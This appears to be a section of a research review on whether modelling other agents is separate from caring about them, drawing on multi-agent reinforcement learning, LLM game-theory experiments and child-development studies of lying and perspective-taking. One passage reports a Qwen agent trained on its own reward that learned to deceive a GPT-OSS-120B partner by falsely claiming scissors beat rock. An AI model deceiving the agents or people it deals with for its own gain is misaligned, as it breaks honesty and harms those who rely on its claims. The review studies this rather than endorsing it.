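In a harder test, one LASE agent played with three selfish learners, which earn almost nothing in a group of their own. One learner took up cleaning in return for gifts from the LASE agent, which collected apples along with the other two learners. When an agent trained on the group's total reward replaced the LASE agent, the group earned about as much, but that agent did all the cleaning and got no apples. Prosocial agents usually end up this way among selfish ones, and the LASE agent avoided it by rewarding another agent for cleaning.

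The gift rule has a weakness, though none of these partners was looking for one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose a LASE agent always cooperates and its partner is selfish and gives no gifts. If the partner always cooperates too, the agent comes to expect it and gives no gifts, so the partner gets 1 point per round. If the partner instead cooperates at random 40% of the time, it gets a gift of 0.6 each time it cooperates and averages 1.36 points per round, while the agent averages 0.04. The agent could raise its own average to about 0.19 by learning to defect. Still, a partner that understands the rule has a reason to stay unpredictable, and a good test of LASE would include training such a partner against it.

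### Concern for others or repayment

LASE's gifts depend on the giver's interests, although Kong and colleagues describe it as a model of empathy. The gift formula measures how much a partner's action raised the agent's own expected reward, not how well the partner is doing. The agent chooses its actions to maximize the reward it has left after gifts, so its social weight w is zero. In Cleanup, the cleaner receives gifts because clean water grows apples for the others, whether or not the cleaner has any apples itself.

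The gifts are not purely selfish, though. A selfish agent that could set its own gifts would give only when it expected something back, as in opponent shaping, and would stop in the last round. LASE gives after every useful surprise because its designers fixed the rule in advance. The gifts work like a debt that the agent has to repay, and they benefit it over time because partners learn to earn them.

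In the last round, a Bayesian Reciprocator also behaves differently from a selfish agent that only reciprocates. Once it is confident that its partner shares its objective, it will give up 1 point so that the partner gets 3, even if they will never meet again. By that test its concern for the partner is real, although this concern spreads through a population only because agents that have it earn more.

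A partner that needs help but has never been able to offer any would be a more demanding test. LASE would give it nothing. A Bayesian Reciprocator meeting it for the first time would help if the benefit were more than twice the cost, since it starts with a w of 0.5. A guilt-averse agent would help only if it thought the partner expected its help, so it would not help a partner that had learned to expect none. An agent with a fixed w of 1 would help whenever the benefit exceeded the cost, but it would also help a partner that was only pretending to be in need.

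## Language-model agents given different goals

Language models are convenient for separating an agent's motive from its modeling of other agents, because an experimenter can give a model a goal in one sentence, or train it on a reward, and leave the rest of the agent alone. But language models already have behavioral tendencies before anyone gives them a goal, so leaving the goal out of the instructions does not set the social weight w to zero.

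*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with human participants in three games: the ultimatum game, a trust game and a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves after seeing the other's choice. GPT-4o cooperated more than people did in all three. As second mover in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it kept cooperating even after its partner had defected, when it had nothing left to predict. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, any agent whose weight w on its partner's payoff is above 1/4 would do the same. But GPT-4o's choices barely changed when the payoffs did, which suggests that it cooperated more out of habit than by weighing its partner's payoff against its own.

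### Goals set by instruction

Yadav and colleagues varied both the agents' goals and their style of reasoning in ultimatum games. Their main score measured how well the agents fit their assigned characters, so it doesn't show whether better reasoning about other players helped or hurt those players.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, cite earlier work in which models suggested cooperative options when the prompt specified prosocial preferences or conditions. They add that such conditions are rarely known in advance outside the laboratory. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) changes the story around a game so that a moral norm conflicts with the model's own payoff, and varies how the opponent behaves. This tests the motives the model already has rather than assigning it a goal, because the model still has to decide how much the norm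 should count.

Instructions can also fail because the model doesn't know how to carry them out. Piche and colleagues prompted an untrained model to reciprocate, as in tit-for-tat. It did so in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where reciprocating means copying the letter the other player last chose, but the same approach did not produce robust cooperation in two games about dividing items. In those games, the model has to work out which requests count as cooperative when each player values the items differently. A low score after a prosocial instruction may therefore reflect a lack of skill.

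### Selfish and moral rewards

Training gives firmer control over the goal. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They rewarded some copies for their own payoff and others for the sum of both players' payoffs, and they penalized a third group for defecting on a partner who had just cooperated. The model and the game stayed the same, so only the goal differed. A moral reward could also make a model give up a selfish strategy it had learned earlier.

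Neither moral reward requires the agent to predict its partner's move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent trained on the sum of both players' payoffs (w = 1) should cooperate whatever it expects its partner to do. The norm-based reward depends on the partner's previous move, which the agent has already seen. Experiments with these rewards can show that changing an agent's motive is enough to change its behavior, but not that modeling other agents contributes anything.

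Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models in four other two-player games, and some of the moral strategies carried over. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games are too similar to the training game, and the training too long, to prove that the models learned anything general. The objection is strongest for games where the same option helps the partner as in training, because choosing it out of habit looks the same as choosing it out of concern for the partner.

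Moral training may also leave a model open to exploitation. Piche and colleagues used their game Trust-and-Split to measure how much an agent can lose this way. In each round, both players draw rock, paper or scissors, and neither can see the other's hand. Each of ten coins is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, they split the coins in proportion to those requests.

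The pair scores the most when the player with the winning hand takes all ten coins, which produces 100 points per round, or 50 each on average as the hands change. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, and the pair scores 55 points per round, or 27.5 each on average.

Piche and colleagues trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, in three ways:

| Trained on | Average with a copy of itself | Against an agent trained on its own reward | That agent's average |
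|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Own reward, with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents in the top two rows differ only in their goal. Rewarding the sum improved their result from the greedy outcome to almost the best possible one, but it also made them easy to exploit. Against a selfish partner, they earned 10 fewer points per round than if they had been greedy too.

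Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method, keeps the selfish goal but accounts for how the partner will respond. It produced much of the cooperation and avoided most of the exploitation. Its agents were still selfish, averaging 44.9 against the unconditionally generous agents trained on the sum, who averaged 37.1.

An ablation shows that the shaping term was responsible. Removing it while leaving the rest of the training unchanged lowered the average from 41.3 to 29.0 in Trust-and-Split and from 2.96 to 1.0, the score for mutual defection, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The selfish goal stayed fixed and only the treatment of the partner changed, so this is direct evidence that a language model can gain from cooperation without a prosocial reward.

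The two comparisons cover three of the four kinds of agent in the four-way comparison. They omit the agent that is trained on the sum of rewards and also shapes its partner. That agent could hardly improve on 49.9 when playing with a copy of itself, so testing it with selfish partners would be more useful.

The training was also unreliable. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo3 7B, another small model, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. They tested the agents in the same games used for training, so the results don't show whether the cooperation would transfer to an unfamiliar game.

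When two selfish agents, each rewarded for its own points, played Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly and then each asked for all the coins. They had the information they needed to divide the coins well, but no reason to do so. An agent trained with the same reward against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B instead learned to mislead it. For example, when the agent held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, the agent would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, accepted such claims.

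### Predictions that do not reach the choice

A designer who builds an agent from a predictor and an objective also writes the step that uses both to choose actions. In a language model, nothing guarantees that its predictions about other agents affect its choices.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, noticed the problem in rock-paper-scissors. They had models play 100 rounds against a partner that always made the same move, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. They recorded the models' moves and separately asked the models to predict the partner's. They then calculated how many points per round a model lost compared with perfect play, and how many it would have lost by choosing the best reply to its own predictions.

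| Player | Correct predictions | Loss if it had followed its predictions | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Random play would score 1 point per round less than perfect play, since its wins and losses cancel out while perfect play wins every round. LLaMA-2 70B therefore played about as badly as random, even though it predicted its partner almost perfectly. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict a partner "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt to it "functional" theory of mind. Both are better described here as other-modeling, since predicting or adapting to a partner that always plays rock hardly requires a theory about its beliefs.

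The researchers also used a coordination game and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, partly to rule out kindness as an explanation for the models' behavior. Kindness could explain why a model doesn't exploit a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is a much less plausible reason for failing to play paper against rock in rock-paper-scissors.

Giving the models a prediction of their partner's next move did not stop them from losing points. Mixtral still lost 0.64 points per round when its instructions included a prediction that was right 92% of the time. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B its partner's actual next move, the model lost 0.24 in rock-paper-scissors and 0.84 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The simple learning program, which had to learn everything by playing, lost less than 0.09 in each game.

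The next test kept this perfect information and put more emphasis on maximizing reward. The loss fell to 0.15 in rock-paper-scissors but only to 0.77 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. So an unclear goal explained part of the failure, but not most of it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models also seemed to have trouble with long inputs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama-3 did much better when given only the payoff table or only the history of play than when given both.

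Cooperation through other-modeling therefore requires accurate predictions about the other agent, a suitable motive, and actions that depend on those predictions. When a language model with a prosocial goal fails to cooperate, or one with a selfish goal fails to exploit, it may have predicted the other agent's behavior correctly but not used the prediction to choose its action.

Models trained to reason at length do better, but not consistently. When its partner always made the same move, the version of DeepSeek-R1 in the table matched or beat the simple program in rock-paper-scissors and the coordination game, and came close in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It acted better than its stated predictions would have allowed, so asking a model what it expects can also understate what it has learned. But against a tit-for-tat partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it lost 4.79 points per round despite correctly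 predicting 88.9% of its partner's moves. An agent can predict a tit-for-tat player well and still do badly if it doesn't recognize that its own moves cause the partner's.

These losses count only the model's own points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to a partner that always makes the same move is to defect, even if that move is to cooperate, while the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate. The reasoning model therefore adapted well when doing so would hurt a cooperative partner, but poorly when it would have helped one. However well it used its predictions, a prosocial model would score poorly on the same test because it would refuse to exploit anyone.

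*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still describes models' predictions as an unreliable guide to their actions. But the reasoning model Riemer and colleagues tested is small and dates from early 2025, so their figures give little idea of how large the gap between prediction and action is in the strongest models of 2026.

### Longer reasoning and smaller contributions

Li and Shirado found that reasoning made GPT-4o less cooperative in a public goods game, even though reasoning might help a model act on what it knows about others. Each of four players had 100 points and could keep them or put them into a pot, which the experimenter doubled and divided equally. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When it had to write out five or six steps of reasoning first, contributions fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking it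 to reconsider its answer had a similar effect.

They also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies:

| Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning counterpart | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same, with extended thinking | 93% |

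Li and Shirado did not measure other-modeling. Their prompts asked which option the model chose, not what it expected the others to do. Better predictions would not have mattered in the single-round game anyway. Contributing costs a player 50 points and gives the other three 50 each, whatever they do. A selfish player should therefore keep its points, and a player with w above 1/3 should contribute, however well or badly either one predicts the others. Their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same property, with a threshold of 1/2. (A player who wants to contribute only if others do would need a prediction.)

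The fall in contributions more likely comes from a change in the model's goal. The researchers didn't tell the model to maximize its own points, but one of the reasoning chains that Li and Shirado describe ended with the step "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", a selfish goal that the model had added itself. Because the experiment varied the amount of reasoning and left the goal open, it can't separate the effect of more reasoning from the effect of a different goal.

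The comparison between companies' models is even weaker, because a reasoning model may differ from its counterpart in training as well as in reasoning length. Claude is the closest to a fair test, since extended thinking is a setting on the same model, and its contributions hardly fell with that setting on.

In a repeated version, groups of four played ten rounds. Four copies of GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points, while four copies of o1 averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less too. Predicting others could have mattered because contributions in one round affected what the others did in the next. But the players were told only that future interactions were uncertain, so even a selfish player with an excellent model of the others had little reason to build goodwill by contributing.

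Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied a longer game with seven copies of a model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent got 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 before dividing them. Agents could also join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from its target.

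| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |

The reasoning models again contributed less than the ordinary ones. Within o3-mini, however, contributions rose with reasoning effort while payoffs fell, which contradicts a simple rule that more reasoning lowers contributions. At high effort, the agents ended up with less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Their contributions should have brought them about 47.5 tokens each, so punishment probably accounts for the difference. These agents earned the least of the three o3-mini groups, although their contributions alone would make them look the most cooperative.

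Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues prompted the models for a decision and a justification, and deliberately left out any goal. Justifications can show that a model is thinking about the other agents, but not whether it predicts them correctly. The researchers associate successful groups with prosocial reasoning and failed ones with self-interested reasoning, which is a correlation between what the models wrote and how they behaved.

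Newer models with similar strategic skill can differ widely in how much they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games. The models were similar in how well they coordinated and how deeply they reasoned about strategy, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The best predictor of a model's cooperation rate was its developer, and the rate could not be inferred from capability benchmark scores. These results are what we would expect if a model's objective were separate from its strategic skill.

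But Affonso compared finished models without changing any model's goal, so this evidence is also only correlational. Models from different developers differ in many ways at once. Even trends within a company are hard to interpret. Cooperation among OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations, while among Google's it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. But the 1.5% is the rate for GPT-5 Nano, a small model, so its size may explain some of the fall.

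## Evidence from people

Researchers can teach people to reason about minds, or change what people stand to gain, and then observe how those people treat each other. But they can't set a person's social weight as they can an agent's.

### Understanding and caring

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person thinks or feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Cognitive empathy overlaps heavily with theory of mind. Neither is quite the same as caring about someone, which would mean having a positive w. A person who shares somebody's distress can end their own discomfort by helping or by leaving, and psychologists have long argued over whether people help for the other person's sake or their own.

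Tests of understanding have right answers. Young children usually take a false-belief test, such as the moved-object example from earlier. Older children need harder questions. In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave nine- and ten-year-olds the Strange Stories test, in which children explain why characters in a story behave oddly. They get 2 points for a correct explanation that mentions what the characters think or want, 1 point for one that mentions only facts, and none for a wrong one.

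Caring is harder to test, so researchers ask people about their feelings or watch what they give up for others. In the dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the division. A selfish dictator gives nothing, however well they understand the recipient. Giving in the dictator game is therefore better evidence of concern than a generous offer in the ultimatum game, which a selfish proposer might make to avoid a refusal.

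Kind lies are also small acts of generosity, and studies of them have separated understanding feelings from sharing them. As Gao and colleagues describe this work, Demedardi and colleagues (2021) found that children who understood emotions better told more kind lies, but more empathic children did not. Thiede and colleagues (2023) increased children's empathy, but the children told no more kind lies than before. Nagar and colleagues (2020) found that children told more kind lies if their parents rated them as good at seeing why others were upset.

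Kindness may still require concern for others despite these results. If nearly all children care enough to spare someone's feelings when they know how, differences in caring will have little effect on who does it, and differences in understanding will matter more. Empathy can also make people less fair. Batson and colleagues found that people who felt empathy for one person favored that person even when this broke norms of equal treatment.

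### Two meta-analyses

If theory of mind is motive-neutral, children who are good at it should be better at both helping and deceiving. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) covers prosocial behavior, and *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) covers lying. Both are meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies.

| | Prosocial behavior | Lying |
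|---|---|---|
| Studies | 76 | 81 |
| Children | 6,432 | 7,826 |
| Ages | 2 to 12 | 2 to 14 |
| Correlation with theory of mind | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Both correlations are small. Theory of mind accounts for about 4% of the variation in prosocial behavior and 5% in lying. If scores followed a bell curve, a child with above-average theory of mind would have about a 56% chance of being above average in prosocial behavior and a 57% chance of being above average in lying. The difference between the two correlations is too small to suggest that theory of mind promotes lying more than prosocial behavior.

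Lying can also be kind. Lee and Imuta compared antisocial and prosocial lies and, according to Gao and colleagues, found that their links to theory of mind were about the same size. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, tested 109 preschoolers and also found a link between false-belief understanding and lies that benefit someone else. We would expect these results if understanding other minds serves both antisocial and prosocial motives.

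Results on cheating are less consistent. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* describes one study in which preschoolers with better theory of mind cheated less in a guessing game. In another study it describes, understanding who has seen what, a basic part of theory of mind, predicted more cheating. A child can cheat without changing what anybody believes, so cheating probably depends less on theory of mind than lying does.

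A correlation also can't show whether theory of mind causes the behavior. Older children tend to be better at many things, and children may learn about minds by lying to people. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. Children who understood that people want different things, and that people know only what they have had a chance to learn, later lied more. False-belief understanding, which psychologists usually treat as the key to lying, did not predict later lying. Lying predicted later improvement in understanding how beliefs affect emotions.

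The more serious problem for the question of motive is that one correlation averages over children who want different things. Suppose theory of mind correlated at 0.4 with prosocial behavior among the two thirds of children who cared most about others, and at −0.2 among the rest. If the two groups were otherwise similar, the overall correlation would be about 0.2, which is close to what Imuta and colleagues found. It would also be about 0.2 if theory of mind made every child slightly kinder. To tell these two possibilities apart, researchers would have to measure how much each child cares about others separately from how the child behaves.

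### Teaching children about minds

Training experiments can test whether theory of mind causes a change in behavior. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Ding and colleagues studied three-year-olds who had consistently failed to lie in a hide-and-seek game, which a child can win by misleading an experimenter about where something is. They formed two groups matched for IQ, theory of mind and executive function (which includes memory and self-control). Each group had six training sessions, one every other day. One group practiced standard theory-of-mind tasks and heard stories full of words about thinking and wanting. The other group learned about physical quantities, for example that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't create more water.

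The children who learned about minds began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted for more than a month. Gao and colleagues report that both groups lied more over six days of testing after the training, but the trained group lied more than the other throughout. The researchers concluded that the children had not just memorized what they were taught, as quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*.

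The word "honest" in the title is a little misleading. These children had failed to lie, but they may have wanted to win all along without realizing that they could make someone believe something false. If so, the training gave them a new way to get what they already wanted and didn't change their motives.

Gao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with kind lies. Children ranked several possible gifts, including comic books, snacks, a garbage bag and a piece of crumpled paper. An assistant then gave each child one of the bad gifts, said she had chosen it personally, and later asked whether the child liked it. Children scored 1 point for pretending to like it and another for backing this up with a plausible explanation. Of the 115 children, 35 lied at the first test and another 14 did not complete the study. The researchers randomly assigned the remaining 66 to two groups, which each had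 four weekly 40-minute sessions. One group discussed what story characters were thinking, and the other discussed physical events.

| | Before | Two weeks after | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (out of 8), trained on minds | 3.9 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| Understanding, control group | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Kind lies (out of 2), trained on minds | 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Kind lies, control group | 0 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

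Kind lies rose and fell with understanding in the trained group, which supports a causal link. But individual children's gains in understanding explained only 6.4% of the variation in kind lies. The trained children also did writing and vocabulary exercises that the control group didn't.

The trained children might also have lied more because they had just spent a month hearing stories about people who lie. Gao and colleagues removed a story about a white lie so that it wouldn't give the children the idea, but they kept other stories about deception. In one, a girl gets a turn on a swing by inventing a message from her friend's mother. But the characters in that story and several others lied for their own benefit, while the children later told lies that spared somebody's feelings, or at least let the children avoid an awkward conversation.

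Training in theory of mind led to selfish lies in one experiment and considerate ones in the other, apparently because the situations rewarded different things. But the children in the two experiments also differed in age by at least six years and received different training. A better experiment would train one group of children, then give each child a chance to lie for a prize and a chance to lie to protect someone's feelings. If training increased both kinds of lying, it would be hard to argue that learning about minds makes children better or worse people.

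### Taking more after thinking about others

Researchers usually ask some adults to consider another person's point of view and compare them with adults who weren't asked. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When perspective taking increases taking*, found that this can change what people say and what they do in opposite directions. *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, from the Program on Negotiation, describes one of their experiments, in which participants divided high-quality chocolate chips in a cookie-baking contest. Half of the participants said how much it would be fair for them to take. The rest first thought about what would be fair for the others, then wrote down a fair amount for each party. The second group said a smaller share was fair for themselves but took more chips.

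Epley and colleagues attribute this to what people expect of each other. Someone who thinks about the other bakers may expect them to grab the chips, and so may grab some first. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* (2006), the same three researchers add that people are especially likely to form such cynical expectations when they are competing.

This explanation doesn't require any change of motive. In the Stag Hunt from earlier, a selfish player who knows that four in five partners hunt stag will also hunt stag. The player then averages 3.2 points, and the partners average 3.8. If thinking about the partner makes the player cynical, and they put the chance that the partner hunts stag at 1/2, they hunt hare instead. Their average falls to 2.8, and their partners' average falls to 0.4.

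The example also shows that these experiments are an awkward test of theory of mind, because they change whether people think about others but not how accurately they do so. In one survey, about 68% of people predicted that taking somebody's perspective would help them judge that person correctly, but it is unclear whether it does. Epley and colleagues' participants may have taken more because they misread the others. If so, the experiment shows the harm done by a bad model of other people, not what people do with a good one.

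An accurate view of others can also cause resentment. In a companion paper, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) suggest that people who have done more than their share of a group's work may become unhappier when they consider the others' contributions, because they notice how small those were. This resembles inequity aversion, since an agent that dislikes being behind can't act on that dislike until it knows how the others are doing.

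### Cheating after thinking about a competitor

Pierce and colleagues (2013) varied the relationship between the perspective-taker and the other person. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy* describes an experiment in which participants recalled either a competitor or someone they had cooperated with, then worked on four anagrams, two of them unsolvable, and reported how many they had solved. Anyone who claimed more than two was lying. Among participants who took the other person's perspective, those who had recalled a competitor were more likely to lie. The paper's abstract, reprinted in *Perspective taking can turn competitors unethical* (Bownds, 2013), reports similar results for devious negotiation tactics and for deceiving a partner.

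Pierce and colleagues argue that people who think about a competitor expect foul play and act first to protect themselves. This explanation makes sense for a negotiation but works less well for the anagram experiment, because participants were only remembering a competitor, who presumably had nothing to gain or lose from the number they reported. Perspective-taking there seems to have affected how participants wanted to behave as well as what they expected from others.

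Pierce and colleagues also describe perspective-taking as an amplifier of relationships, which would mean it isn't neutral. Suppose that taking another person's perspective doubles the weight w that someone gives to that person's payoff. Doubling w from 0.3 to 0.6 would make someone willing to give up 1 point so that the other person gained 2. Doubling it from −0.3 to −0.6 would make someone willing to give up 1 point so that the other person lost 2. The original motive would still determine whether someone helps or harms the other person, as the neutral view says, but perspective-taking would strengthen that motive.

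The evidence for such an effect is not yet strong. Neither the chocolate-chip experiment nor the anagram experiment was a large, preregistered study of the kind psychologists now prefer. The best recent evidence on the setting concerns competition alone. In a project published in 2023, 45 research teams each designed their own experiment on whether competition makes people behave less morally, with 18,123 participants in all. Together they found a small harmful effect, but the estimates varied a great deal between designs. The teams weren't replicating Pierce and colleagues, but this variation is a good reason not to put much weight on any single design, including the anagram experiment.

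### Understanding as a source of concern

The case against neutrality in people is serious. Many experiments have found that people who imagine another person's situation like that person more, feel more compassion for them and help them more. If understanding somebody tends to make us care about them, a better model raises w, and we can't improve a person's understanding while holding their motive fixed.

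But these experiments often tell participants to imagine how the other person feels. That draws attention to suffering and may suggest that the experimenter expects sympathy, so it could change people's motives without improving their understanding. In a cleaner test, experimenters would teach participants an emotionally neutral fact about another person's beliefs, then see whether they became more generous in a dictator game. The result would also have to hold when the other person is a rival, since the chocolate-chip and anagram experiments suggest that thinking about a rival can make people behave worse.

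The other objection is that people may reason about minds better for some purposes than for others. Tsoi and colleagues found this in adults as well as children. The adults played the same sticker game online and won pictures of stickers by pointing to the empty cup. They thought the other player was a person, but it was a program that always chose the cup they pointed to.

| Participants | Won when competing | Won when cooperating |
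|---|---|---|
| 194 adults, each playing one version | 51% | 71% |
| 174 adults, each playing both versions | 66% | 81% |

Adults in the second group took about the same time to respond in both versions. They preferred the cooperative game and felt better about misleading a partner in it, but the difference in success remained after Tsoi and colleagues accounted for these preferences and feelings.

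I doubt that the adult results show weaker theory of mind in competition, because the competitive game is harder to play well. A real opponent who suspects a trick will choose the other cup. A player who points to the empty cup at random half the time will win half the time whatever the opponent does, and no other strategy guarantees as much. The adults in the first group won 51% of their competitive rounds. Random pointing gives up half the available stickers against a program that always chooses the cup the player points to, but the players didn't know at first that their opponent would do this. When both players win together, the partner has no reason to distrust the player, so the player doesn't have to outguess the partner.

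The players' choices fit this account. Adults in the second group switched between honest and misleading answers about 1.2 times in four competitive rounds and 0.6 times in four cooperative ones. Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that adults may have been trying to confuse their opponents or reasoning about what their opponents thought of them, and that either could have lowered their scores.

The children's results are harder to explain away, because the 120 four-year-olds switched about equally often in both versions, and few children that age would be working out what an opponent thinks they think. The goal also did not affect their performance on a memory question or a test of self-control. But the advantage appeared only in the younger four-year-olds, and Tsoi and colleagues had not predicted an age difference, so the result needs to be replicated.

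The children may also have felt freer to mislead someone when both players would benefit. *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior* reports that when only they could gain from a lie, four- and five-year-olds often predict that they will tell the truth and then lie. When both sides could gain, their predictions matched their behavior more closely. A child who feels uneasy about a selfish lie might point to the right cup in some rounds despite knowing how to mislead the experimenter.

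Earlier brain research by Tsoi and colleagues suggests that adults use theory of mind about equally whether they are trying to be predictable to a partner or unpredictable to an opponent. If so, a person's goal may have less effect on how much they think about other minds than on how they use their conclusions.
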